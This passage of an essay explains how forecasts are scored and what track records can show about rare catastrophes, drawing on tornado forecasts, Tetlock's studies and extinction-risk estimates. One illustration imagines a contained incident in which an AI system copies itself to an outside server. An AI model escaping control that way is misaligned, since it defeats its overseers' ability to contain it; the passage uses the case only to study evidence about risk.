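28 ÷ 51 − 72 ÷ 2,752 ≈ 0.523

M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, arrived at a measure that equals Peirce's number multiplied by the difference between the tornado rates after the two kinds of forecast:

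0.523 × (28 ÷ 100 − 23 ÷ 2,703) ≈ 0.142

Murphy's formula also gives Doolittle's number. If we read Finley's warnings as forecasts of 100% and the rest as 0%, his Brier score is 95 ÷ 2,803 ≈ 0.034, almost twice the 0.018 for always forecasting 0%. The calibration error is 0.0186, the resolution 0.0025 and the uncertainty term 0.0179. Most of the error therefore comes from reading "favourable for tornadoes" as "certain", which Finley never claimed. Recalibrating the forecasts to 28% for warnings and 0.85% for the rest removes the calibration error and gives a skill score of 0.0025 ÷ 0.0179 ≈ 0.142.

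These measures can disagree about whether a change is an improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Finley had issued 545 warnings, catching 45 of the 51 tornadoes but raising 500 false alarms. Peirce's measure would rise from 0.52 to 0.70, and Gilbert's would fall from 0.22 to 0.06. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, notes that when events are rare, Peirce's measure comes close to the plain share of events caught. False alarms then lower the score very little, because their number is divided by the large number of occasions without a tornado. Whether they should count for more depends on what people do when they hear a warning, and Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit per forecast.

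Even the table's counts are uncertain. Finley had over 800 reporting stations and thought them too few for the territory, so some of his 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

### Judging forecasters only on disasters

After a disaster, newspapers usually ask who saw it coming and seldom consult a table like Finley's. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point to the economists who became famous for predicting the financial crisis of 2007–08, and to the Italian scientists who were tried for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court sentenced six of the scientists to six years in prison for manslaughter, but Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

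If forecasters face judgement only after disasters, their best strategy is to predict disaster all the time. Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated cases of a quantity that one can picture as a day's wind speed relative to normal. A third of its variance was knowable in advance and the rest was chance. A perfect forecaster knew everything that could be known. A second forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of wind speeds. An "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but always added two and a half standard deviations to the forecast. Here are their average log scores, with the sign reversed so that lower is better:

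| Forecaster | All cases | Only the highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best on the extreme days. It has this advantage when the quantity is hard to predict, as catastrophes usually are. When Lerch and colleagues made most of the variation predictable, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extreme days.

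The same thing happens with yes-or-no questions. Suppose that Anna believes a disaster has probability p, and that her score counts w times as much if the disaster happens as it does otherwise. Under the Brier score, her best forecast is no longer p but

wp ÷ (wp + 1 − p)

Suppose a forecaster believes a disaster has a 1% chance of happening. If disasters count 20 times as much as other outcomes in her score, she gets the best expected score by reporting 0.2 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 17%. If only disasters count, she does best by reporting 100%. So a proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, stops being proper once the weight depends on the outcome.

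Selecting cases by outcome is also unfair to honest forecasters. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that even well-calibrated forecasts look too mild when cases are selected this way. Finley's recalibrated forecasts, for example, gave a probability of 28% to 28 of the tornadoes and 0.85% to the other 23, an average of only 16% for events that all happened. A journalist who looked only at those 51 occasions would conclude that the forecaster had badly underestimated the danger, although the calibration was perfect.

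Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in real forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. Over the whole period, a model whose parameters could change over time scored better than a simpler one, with a log score of 0.83 against 1.04 for forecasts one quarter ahead (lower is better). In the worst tenth or so of quarters, the simpler model scored better, at 1.63 against 2.02. For inflation, scoring only the extreme quarters made all four models look better at forecasting a year ahead than a quarter ahead, which is hard to believe.

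Their remedy is to score every case. Cases can safely be grouped by forecast, as in Murphy's formula, but not by outcome. Some proper scores give extra weight to the extreme part of a forecast without dropping the ordinary days, and these rank the perfect forecaster first again. But they don't extract much more evidence from the same data. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, shows that if one of two fully specified models is true, no test detects the truth more often than a likelihood-ratio test with the same false-positive rate. The ordinary log score already uses this ratio, because the difference between the two models' total scores is its logarithm.

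### What scores can't measure about the worst cases

People who worry about catastrophes often want to know how bad the worst case could be, or how quickly the probability falls as the damage grows. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that no scoring rule makes the true answer to such a question the only one with the best expected score.

Suppose a forecaster has to state the highest possible flood on a river. If floods there never exceed 10 metres, a good scoring rule must give "10" a better expected score than "20", by some margin. Now suppose each flood has a tiny chance of following a second pattern, in which floods can reach 20 metres. The highest possible flood is now 20 metres, however small that chance is, so the rule must give "20" the better expected score. But a small enough chance changes the expected scores too little to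 close the margin, and "10" still scores better. No rule can therefore reward the right answer in every case.

Forecasters can sometimes get around such a problem by predicting other quantities. No scoring rule works directly for the variance, for example, but forecasters can calculate it from the average and the average square, both of which can be scored. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that, under mild conditions, the tail properties they studied can't be calculated from any finite list of well-behaved quantities that can be scored.

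Asking for the whole probability distribution doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose floods can't exceed 10 metres, and a forecast is correct except that it gives a one-in-a-million chance to the account in which they can reach 20 metres. The forecast's highest possible flood is twice the true one, but its expected score is worse by at most about a millionth of a fixed amount. The true distribution still has the best expected score, but its advantage shrinks towards zero as the forecast gives the wrong account less probability.

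Despite these theorems, a yes-or-no question such as "Will a flood exceed 15 metres by 2100?" can still be scored, because it fixes a threshold and the Brier and log scores are strictly proper for the probability of crossing it. Lerch and colleagues mention such questions as one way to evaluate forecasts of extremes. Brehmer and Strokorb write that high quantiles, such as the flood level exceeded in only one year in a hundred, are also easier to score than the properties in their theorems.

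The theorems matter when someone infers accuracy on the worst cases from accuracy on ordinary ones. If Anna has forecast the yearly cost of cyberattacks well, her score is almost no evidence of whether her distribution is right for an attack a thousand times larger than any so far. Even where a suitable score exists, there may be too few cases to use it. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives both warnings when discussing a newer family of forecasting models.

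### Records in which nothing happened

Finley had 51 tornadoes to work with. Forecasts of global catastrophe usually leave a one-sided record, meaning a set of settled questions that all came out the same way. If the event never happened, uncertainty and resolution are both zero, which leaves

Brier score = calibration error = average of p²

When a catastrophe doesn't happen, the lowest forecast gets the best score. Suppose Anna gives some catastrophe a 5% chance every year for 20 years, Ben gives it 1%, and Carl gives it 0% because he has never thought about it. If it never happens, Anna's Brier score is 0.0025, Ben's is 0.0001 and Carl's is a perfect zero. Their skill scores can't be calculated, because the reference forecast also scores zero and the formula would divide by it.

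Suppose Anna was right and the chance was 5% a year. The probability of twenty quiet years would be 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%, so Anna had more than a one-in-three chance of coming last of the three. Her Brier score is 25 times Ben's, but it would also have been 25 times his after a single quiet year, so the ratio doesn't reflect how much evidence has accumulated. The likelihood ratio is a better measure of the evidence from the 20 years. It is (0.99 ÷ 0.95)²⁰ ≈ 2.3 in Ben's favour, enough to move a reader who gave the two forecasts even odds to about 70% for Ben's.

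Mixing catastrophe questions with ordinary ones hides the problem. Suppose a tournament has 100 questions about catastrophes, none of which happen, and 100 about close elections, half of which resolve yes. A forecaster gives every catastrophe a 1% chance and every election question 50%. The overall base rate is 25%, so uncertainty is 0.1875. Resolution is 0.0625, because the observed frequency in each group is 25 percentage points from the base rate. The skill score is about 0.33, even though the forecaster knew only that catastrophes are rarer than election wins.

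### How many quiet years it takes

Each quiet year yields a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.04 in Ben's favour. A ratio of 20 would move a reader from even odds to about 95%. The number of quiet years needed to reach it is

ln 20 ÷ ln(0.99 ÷ 0.95) = 2.996 ÷ 0.0412 ≈ 73

Even if Ben is right that the risk is 1% a year, the chance of 73 quiet years in a row is only 0.99⁷³ ≈ 48%. A single catastrophe that people survived would yield a ratio of 5 in Anna's favour and cancel about 39 quiet years. Smaller risks take much longer to tell apart, and distinguishing 0.1% a year from 0.5% in the same way takes about 747 quiet years.

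Finley gathered 2,803 cases in three months because he made new forecasts every day for 18 districts. If a risk affects many places independently, their records can be combined, and 73 quiet countries in one year would provide as much evidence as 73 quiet years in one country. For a risk to the whole planet, each year adds only one case.

The sum also assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. In most threat models for AI, the danger grows as systems become more capable. If Anna's 5% applies only once AI can run a company without human help, and she gives the same low chance as Ben until then, the quiet years before that point have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they don't count against her.

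Real disagreements about extinction are harder still to settle this way. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median superforecaster, someone chosen for accuracy in earlier tournaments, gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. If humanity survives to 2100, the likelihood ratio will be

0.9962 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.03

in favour of the superforecasters. A reader who began at even odds would end at 50.7%. The experts' figure is almost eight times the superforecasters', but both groups expect survival, so survival can't do much to separate them.

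### The forecasts that nobody will score

If extinction did happen, the ratio would be 3 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 7.9 in the experts' favour, but nobody would be left to calculate it. Extinction forecasts can therefore be scored only if extinction does not happen, which is the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma. Setting w to zero in the earlier formula, so that disasters never count, makes 0% the best forecast whatever the forecaster believes, so a tournament that pays people for accuracy on extinction questions gives them a financial incentive to forecast 0%.

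Some philosophers think this missing half of the record distorts the evidence as well as the incentives. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that past records make us underestimate any catastrophe that could have prevented us from existing. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in some period and a 10% chance that its people survive one. About 500 planets have no eruption, and people survive on 50 of the 500 that do. People on only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or one in 11, would find an eruption in their past. The true chance is one in two, 5.5 times as high.

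The gap grows as the catastrophe becomes more lethal. If nobody could survive an eruption, every inhabited planet would have a record free of eruptions, however common they were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe us out. They apply this reasoning to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and giant solar flares, where estimates rely on traces found on Earth. Evidence from beyond Earth is less affected. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a passing star by counting nearby stars.

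Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this is a mistake, because survival is itself evidence that the rate is low. Suppose, for example, that people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which they survived. They know they had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, and they want to compare eruption rates of one in 11 and one in two.

At a rate of one in 11, the chance of surviving all 11 periods is (1 − 0.9 ÷ 11)¹¹ ≈ 0.39. At one in two, it is 0.55¹¹ ≈ 0.0014. Survival alone therefore favours the low rate by about 281 to 1. Among survivors, the probability of exactly one eruption is 0.099 at the low rate and 0.386 at the high one, so the fact that there was exactly one favours the high rate by about 3.9 to 1. The combined evidence favours the low rate by 281 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 72 to 1, even though Ćirković and colleagues are right that a survivor's record contains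 unusually few eruptions.

Ignoring lethality gives the same answer. The probability of one eruption in 11 periods is 11 × (1/11) × (10/11)¹⁰ ≈ 0.386 at the low rate and 11 × (1/2)¹¹ ≈ 0.0054 at the high rate, so the ratio is again 72. Including survival multiplies both probabilities by 10%, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The people in the example can estimate the eruption rate just as they would estimate how often a coin lands heads.

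Thomas argues that Earth's survival is evidence of a low eruption rate, even though we couldn't have found evidence of our own extinction. The intuition behind the anthropic shadow is that not finding such evidence therefore tells us nothing. Thomas compares this with fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Catching only large fish normally tells you nothing about small ones. But if you know that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes shows that there are no small fish, even though you couldn't have caught one. Thomas also imagines a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth and studies the same geological record. The Martian should clearly treat Earth's survival as evidence of a low eruption rate. A human who knows everything the Martian knows, and also knows that he is the human, has no reason to disagree.

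Thomas makes the same objection to a 2019 estimate of natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, which is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. The three researchers worried that a species might need a long time to become able to study its own past, so anyone asking the question would find a long history whatever the risk. They corrected for this, and if a species needed the full 200,000 years, their correction would make the long history no evidence about the risk. Thomas replies that the correction assumes survival when it should count it as evidence.

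Thomas's argument seems right for people who know how the eruptions work and what the record contains, but it assumes that people should match their beliefs to the known chances once they know who they are. Some philosophers reject that premise. Someone might instead match their beliefs to the chances before knowing who they are, and then ask how likely they were to be this particular person. They had a better chance of being that person in a world with fewer people, so finding out who they are would be evidence for such worlds, and therefore for early extinction. This reasoning is close to the "doomsday argument", which philosophers have disputed for decades.

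For AI, the disagreement makes very little practical difference. If Thomas is right, survival to 2100 favours the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a ratio of 1.03, compared with a ratio of 1 if survival is not evidence either way. Ćirković and colleagues themselves say that we can seldom learn much from deep history about dangers that people create.

### Precursors and near misses

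Forecasters could be scored on events that are more common than the catastrophe. Small asteroids hit the Earth more often than large ones, and most accounts of an AI catastrophe include earlier failures that people would survive. Ćirković and colleagues suggest that extrapolating from smaller impacts could reduce the bias in the crater record. But they warn that nobody knows where the extrapolation should start, and that long-run averages hide changes in the number of asteroids over time.

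This approach can work very well if both sides agree on how often a precursor leads to the catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Anna and Ben both think a serious AI security failure has a 2% chance of growing into a catastrophe. Anna expects 2.5 such failures a year and Ben expects 0.5, so they put the yearly risk of catastrophe at about 5% and 1%, as before. Over the next two years there are five failures, all of which engineers contain. If failures occur independently and at a steady rate, the likelihood ratio is

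(2.5 ÷ 0.5)⁵ × e^−(5 − 1) = 3,125 × 0.0183 ≈ 57

in Anna's favour. Two years have yielded more evidence than 73 quiet years would have. The containment of all five doesn't affect the ratio, because Anna and Ben gave it the same probability.

But suppose they agree that there will be two failures a year and disagree about how dangerous each one is. Anna thinks 2.5% would become catastrophes and Ben thinks 0.5%, so their yearly risks are again about 5% and 1%. When engineers shut down an AI system that has copied itself to an outside server, Anna attributes the escape to luck, while Ben credits the safeguards. Counting such failures can't settle the argument, since both expected the same number. Each contained failure gives a likelihood ratio of only 0.995 ÷ 0.975 ≈ 1.02 in Ben's favour. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take 148 of them, or 74 years at two a year, so the near misses would save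 no time. They help only if Anna and Ben can find out some other way how often this kind of failure becomes a catastrophe.

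## Political experts: what a long record shows about judgement

Elections, coups and currency crises are far more common than global catastrophes, so people who forecast politics can build up long records. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected the best-known set of these records and described it in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reported that he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years, asking them about subjects inside and outside their own fields. They made roughly 28,000 predictions between 1984 and 2003 according to PanAm Post's *Why Experts Almost Always Get It Wrong* (2019), but PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site, gives 82,361. Most questions had three possible answers, so the larger figure probably counts the probability of each answer separately.

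The answers to the main questions were known within one, three or five years. Experts chose their probabilities from an 11-point scale, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, so the forecasts at each step form one group in Murphy's formula and nobody has to choose bins. Tetlock's measures of calibration and discrimination correspond to Murphy's calibration error and resolution.

### Experts against simple rules

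The economist John Kay wrote in a newspaper column that the experts did slightly better than random guessing and worse than simple rules that project the recent past forward. They had little advantage over "dilettantes", meaning well-read people from other fields, though both groups did much better than undergraduates who had read a one-page summary. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that more elaborate statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin.

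Some retellings are harsher, such as the journalist Lehrer's, which said that the pundits picked the right answer less than 33% of the time and that a chimp throwing darts would therefore have beaten most of them. A follow-up study, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), denies that the book showed this and complains that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Random guessing is also harder to beat than it sounds, because whoever wrote the three answers had already left out the absurd ones. Collins mentions the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Tetlock was harder on the experts than they deserved.

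### Foxes and hedgehogs

Political ideology made no significant difference to accuracy, and famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones. Style of thinking mattered most. Tetlock described two styles using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while "foxes" know many small things, distrust grand theories and piece together evidence that may conflict. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs.

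Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists scores on which higher is better. Hedgehogs scored −0.025, random guessing −0.01, and the base rate of the period 0. The scale appears to be resolution minus calibration error, which would explain why the base rate scores exactly zero. If so, hedgehogs may well have had some knowledge and still scored below random guessing because they were overconfident.

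Foxes also changed their minds more when events surprised them. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that foxes adjusted their confidence by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule prescribes, and hedgehogs by 19%. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory, and then an event occurs that was four times as likely under the rival theory. The odds should fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so the expert's confidence should drop by 30 points, to 50%. A typical fox would drop to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after a surprise.

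Tetlock compared groups of people, and a group can do badly even though one of its members is right. His result therefore doesn't necessarily count against a particular threat model that relies on one strong theory, such as the theory that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to seek power. Suppose ten hedgehogs hold ten incompatible theories, and each gives 90% to a different outcome, exactly one of which will happen. Nine of them get a Brier score of 0.81 and one gets 0.01, for an average of 0.73. A fox who gives each outcome 10% averages 0.09. The fox does much better than the average hedgehog even though one hedgehog was right, and the averages don't show which one.

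The finding is a reason to discount a hedgehog's confidence. If Anna applies one theory to everything and gives a 90% chance of disaster, her number is probably too extreme. The same discount applies to Ben if his doubts come from a single idea, such as that new technologies always spread slowly. A fox can give Anna's theory a 20% chance of being right and still worry about the disaster it predicts.

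### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's book left open whether people could learn to forecast better. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament between university teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers worked on one entry, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament, both of which the project won.

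The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The project assigned them at random to work alone, to work alone but see others' forecasts, to work in teams, or to trade in a prediction market. It also gave some of them about 45 minutes of training in techniques such as starting from base rates. Over two years they answered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and participants could revise their forecasts at any time.

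After the first year, the project put the 60 best performers into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. The table gives second-year scores on Brier's original scale, which is double the modern one. It covers questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
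| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last week. Forecasters picked their own questions, which could explain part of the gap, but superforecasters still led by a wide margin when Mellers and colleagues standardised the scores within each question.

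Forecasters' accuracy persisted from year to year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of 0.65 between their accuracy in one year and the next, so someone two standard deviations better than average one year would be expected to be about 1.3 better the next. If the first result had been luck, the expected advantage would be zero. Slate Star Codex reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status the following year, compared with the 2% or so expected from luck alone.

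But these figures may exaggerate how much of the skill belongs to the individual. Superforecasters had the best teammates in their second year, and working in a team improved accuracy for everyone. Ordinary participants also often stayed in the same condition for both years, so someone in a good team would look consistently skilled partly because of the team.

### Calibration, resolution or less noise

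Mellers and colleagues found that training, teamwork and elite teams all improved both calibration and resolution. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the improvement into the three parts named in its title. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how closely a forecaster's reading of the evidence follows what will happen. Noise is variation in a forecaster's judgements that is unrelated to the outcome.

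They illustrate the terms with two tosses of a fair coin. Forecasters must give the probability that both land heads. One sees the first toss and says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Another sees the first toss and an unrelated one, mistakes the unrelated toss for the second toss, and says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. Both have the same information about the outcome, but the second forecaster's predictions also contain noise.

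Murphy's formula does not keep noise separate. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has a resolution of 0.0625. When the second says 100%, two heads follow half the time, and when the second says 0%, they follow one time in six. That gives

calibration error = ¼ × (1 − ½)² + ¾ × (0 − ⅙)² ≈ 0.083

resolution = ¼ × (½ − ¼)² + ¾ × (⅙ − ¼)² ≈ 0.021

Noise has therefore made the second forecaster's calibration worse and removed two-thirds of the resolution. A reader who saw only Murphy's terms might conclude that the second forecaster knew less than the first, even though both had seen the toss that mattered.

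Satopää and colleagues fitted their model to forecasts made 30 days before yes-or-no questions settled. For the 140 questions on which they compared superforecasters with others, they estimated how much each component reduced the Brier score:

| Source of improvement | Superforecasters against untrained individuals | Superforecasters against trained teams |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise | 23.5% | 16.9% |
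| Less bias | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| More information | 8.1% | 6.4% |

In both comparisons, about half of the estimated gain came from less noise. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owed their success more to discipline than to unusually sharp readings of the news. Superforecasters still had much better information, scoring 0.60 against 0.32 for untrained individuals on a scale where 1 means knowing the outcome.

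The shares depend on the model, which fits only roughly. It implies a Brier score of about 0.25 for the untrained individuals, who scored 0.19. Satopää and colleagues also acknowledge that some of what they call noise could be a systematic effect missing from the model. If they are broadly right, much of a superforecaster's advantage comes from turning evidence into probabilities carefully. That skill could also help with questions about AI, but it wouldn't supply knowledge of how AI systems work.

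In the last ten days or so before a question settled, superforecasters in the tournament also pushed their probabilities too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they did this because they wanted to come first. Someone who believes 5% but says 0.5% scores slightly better if the event doesn't happen, which is the usual outcome, and much worse if it does. Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe, but that doesn't necessarily give them the best chance of winning.

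### Forecasts over 25 years

Nearly all of this evidence concerns events less than five years away, and most of the Good Judgment Project's questions settled within months. Tetlock had also asked some longer-range questions. In 1988, 13 people estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a similar list and also answered 40 questions about secession and changes to borders. The last of the 25-year questions settled in 2022.

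Tetlock and colleagues classed people as experts if the subject was central to their professional work. The results below are Brier scores. The base-rate rule gives every question the frequency that turned out to be correct for that subject and period, which nobody could have known in advance:

| Subject and horizon | Base-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
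| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Expertise helped with forecasts about nuclear weapons but not with those about borders. Errors on borders also grew about two and a half times as fast with each added year as errors on nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, experts and non-experts were almost equally well calibrated, with errors of 0.002 and 0.003, but experts had better resolution, at 0.046 against 0.023. Experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. This fits the common hypothesis that practice improves calibration and knowledge of the subject improves resolution, which *Efforts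 to improve the accuracy of our judgments* finds plausible.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear forecasting is easier because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political science has no comparable account of why borders move. They also admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and that participants had to guess quickly, spending about a minute on each country.

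The small number of events is an even bigger limitation. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers. The study counts each country again for every starting year and horizon, so these three countries account for all ten positive outcomes, five of them from Pakistan. Experts who were right about Pakistan in 1988 were likely to be right about it in 1997, so the ten outcomes are much weaker evidence than ten separate events would be.

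### Why short-range skill may not carry over

Forecasters who predict well one year ahead may not do so 25 years ahead, partly because different causes matter. Whether a government falls by spring may depend on the size of its majority and the date of a vote. The country's borders in 25 years depend more on its economy, its neighbours and the loyalties of people who are now children. A forecaster can be excellent at following parliamentary politics and know little about these slower causes.

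Small errors also add up. If the yearly chance of some disaster is constant, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − (1 − yearly chance)ᵀ

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63% over a century. A 0.5% yearly chance compounds to 39%. Scoring the two forecasts over one year could hardly distinguish them, but over a century they differ by 24 percentage points.

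Long-range forecasters also get less feedback. Participants in the Good Judgment Project could learn from around a hundred outcomes a year. Someone who made 25-year forecasts in 1997 had to wait until 2022 to find out how they had done, and few people work long enough to make a third attempt. Forecasters might learn from other people's old forecasts instead, but many of those are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes one from 1980 that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, but the forecast came without a probability or a margin of error, so nobody can say whether it was right.

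In 1997, Tetlock also asked about the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Experts on nuclear proliferation gave 5% for the next 10 years and non-experts 13%. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave 40% and 42%. The experts have the better record so far because no one has used a nuclear weapon, but the groups nearly agree about the century, so that record can't help a reader choose between their long-range forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the experts a Brier score of 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73.

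Superforecasters' track records therefore give only indirect support to their low estimates of extinction risk from AI. Their habits of judgement may carry over to this question, but nobody has tested whether their accuracy does.

### Good calibration without any knowledge

On nuclear weapons, non-experts were almost as well calibrated as experts despite knowing much less. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that even a forecaster who knows nothing about a process can become well calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, including one produced by an opponent trying to prevent it.

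In a version that Foster published in 1999, the forecaster uses the labels 5%, 15%, 25% and so on, each covering a band ten points wide. If she hasn't used some label yet, or if the share of times the event has happened after it lies inside its band, she uses that label now. Otherwise, the event must have happened too often after some label and too seldom after the next one up. The lowest label can only be wrong by being too low, and the highest only by being too high, so the error must change direction somewhere between them.

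Suppose the switch comes between 65% and 75%, whose bands meet at 70%. The 65% forecasts have been followed by six more events than a 70% rate would give, and the 75% forecasts by three fewer. The forecaster now chooses at random, saying 65% with probability one-third and 75% with probability two-thirds. She tracks the sum of the squared errors, which is 6² + 3² = 45.

If the event happens, either the 6 rises to 6.3 or the 3 falls to 2.7:

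expected new sum = ⅓ × (6.3² + 3²) + ⅔ × (6² + 2.7²) = 45.09

If it doesn't happen, either the 6 falls to 5.3 or the 3 rises to 3.7:

expected new sum = ⅓ × (5.3² + 3²) + ⅔ × (6² + 3.7²) = 45.49

With probabilities of one-third and two-thirds, the expected harm to one label almost cancels the expected benefit to the other, whatever the outcome. The sum grows by less than 1 per forecast on average, so after 10,000 forecasts it should be no more than about 10,000. A typical label's error is then at most √10,000 = 100 events, or 1% of the total, and this percentage shrinks as the record gets longer.

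The theorem requires that the forecaster can choose forecasts at random and that the opponent fixes each outcome before seeing the forecast. Otherwise the opponent could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it whenever the forecast was higher. The record must also be long. Even then, the calibration is only as fine as the bands, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any resolution.

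In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that a very broad class of tests, including stricter ones, has the same weakness. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts, and anyone who knows the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing can use a randomized strategy that also passes at least 95% of the time, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

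In the proof, the test is a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the process. If the opponent had to reveal the process first, the forecaster could report its probabilities and pass 95% of the time. The minimax theorem of game theory shows that when both players can choose at random, the forecaster can do as well by moving first. She can therefore prepare a strategy before learning anything about the process and still pass 95% of the time.

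This result does not apply to a test that demands high resolution, because such a test does not meet the result's second condition. The ignorant forecaster would usually fail the test, but so would a perfectly informed forecaster in a town where showers form with little warning.

### Comparing two experts

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) that testing two experts against each other works much better than testing one alone. Their test uses the likelihood ratio.

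Suppose Anna knows the true probability of an event, p, and reports it, while Ben says q. If the event happens, the ratio in Ben's favour is multiplied by q/p, and if it doesn't, by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The average multiplier is

p × (q/p) + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1

Ben's ratio starts at 1, so its expected value is still 1 after any number of questions. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 20 at most one time in 20. Ben therefore has at most a 5% chance of finishing 20 to 1 ahead of Anna, however he chooses his forecasts. Choosing at random doesn't help him the way it did in Sandroni's game, because he now has to beat someone whose forecasts contain real knowledge of the process.

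Ben can avoid losing clearly by staying close to Anna. Al-Najjar and Weinstein proved that after enough questions, the test very probably either picks the informed expert or finds that the two experts' forecasts were close on all but a limited number of questions. How many questions it takes depends on how much they disagree. If the true probability is 80% and Ben says 60%, Anna's log score gains an average of

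0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.092

on each question, so she needs about 33 questions to reach a ratio of 20. If the truth is 52% and Ben says 50%, she needs about 3,700. Threat models that imply almost the same events over the next few years are in the second position, and even a long contest between their supporters may not separate them.

The theorem also requires that one of the two experts knows the true probabilities. If neither does, the test still tends to favour whoever is less wrong on the questions asked, but it can't show that the winner knows much. Nobody knows the true probability of losing control of AI by 2060. If Anna beats Ben on questions about the next few years, her probabilities for those years were better than his, but both could still be badly wrong about 2060.

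## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: accuracy set against beliefs about extinction

Tetlock's earlier studies couldn't show whether people who forecast the next year or two well are also better judges of the next century. In 2022 he and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that might eventually help answer this. They asked the same people about the next few years and about human extinction by 2100, so that they could later check whether the more accurate forecasters had been more worried or less.

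Shortly before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject. Forecasters wait too long to learn how accurate they were, and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### How the tournament worked

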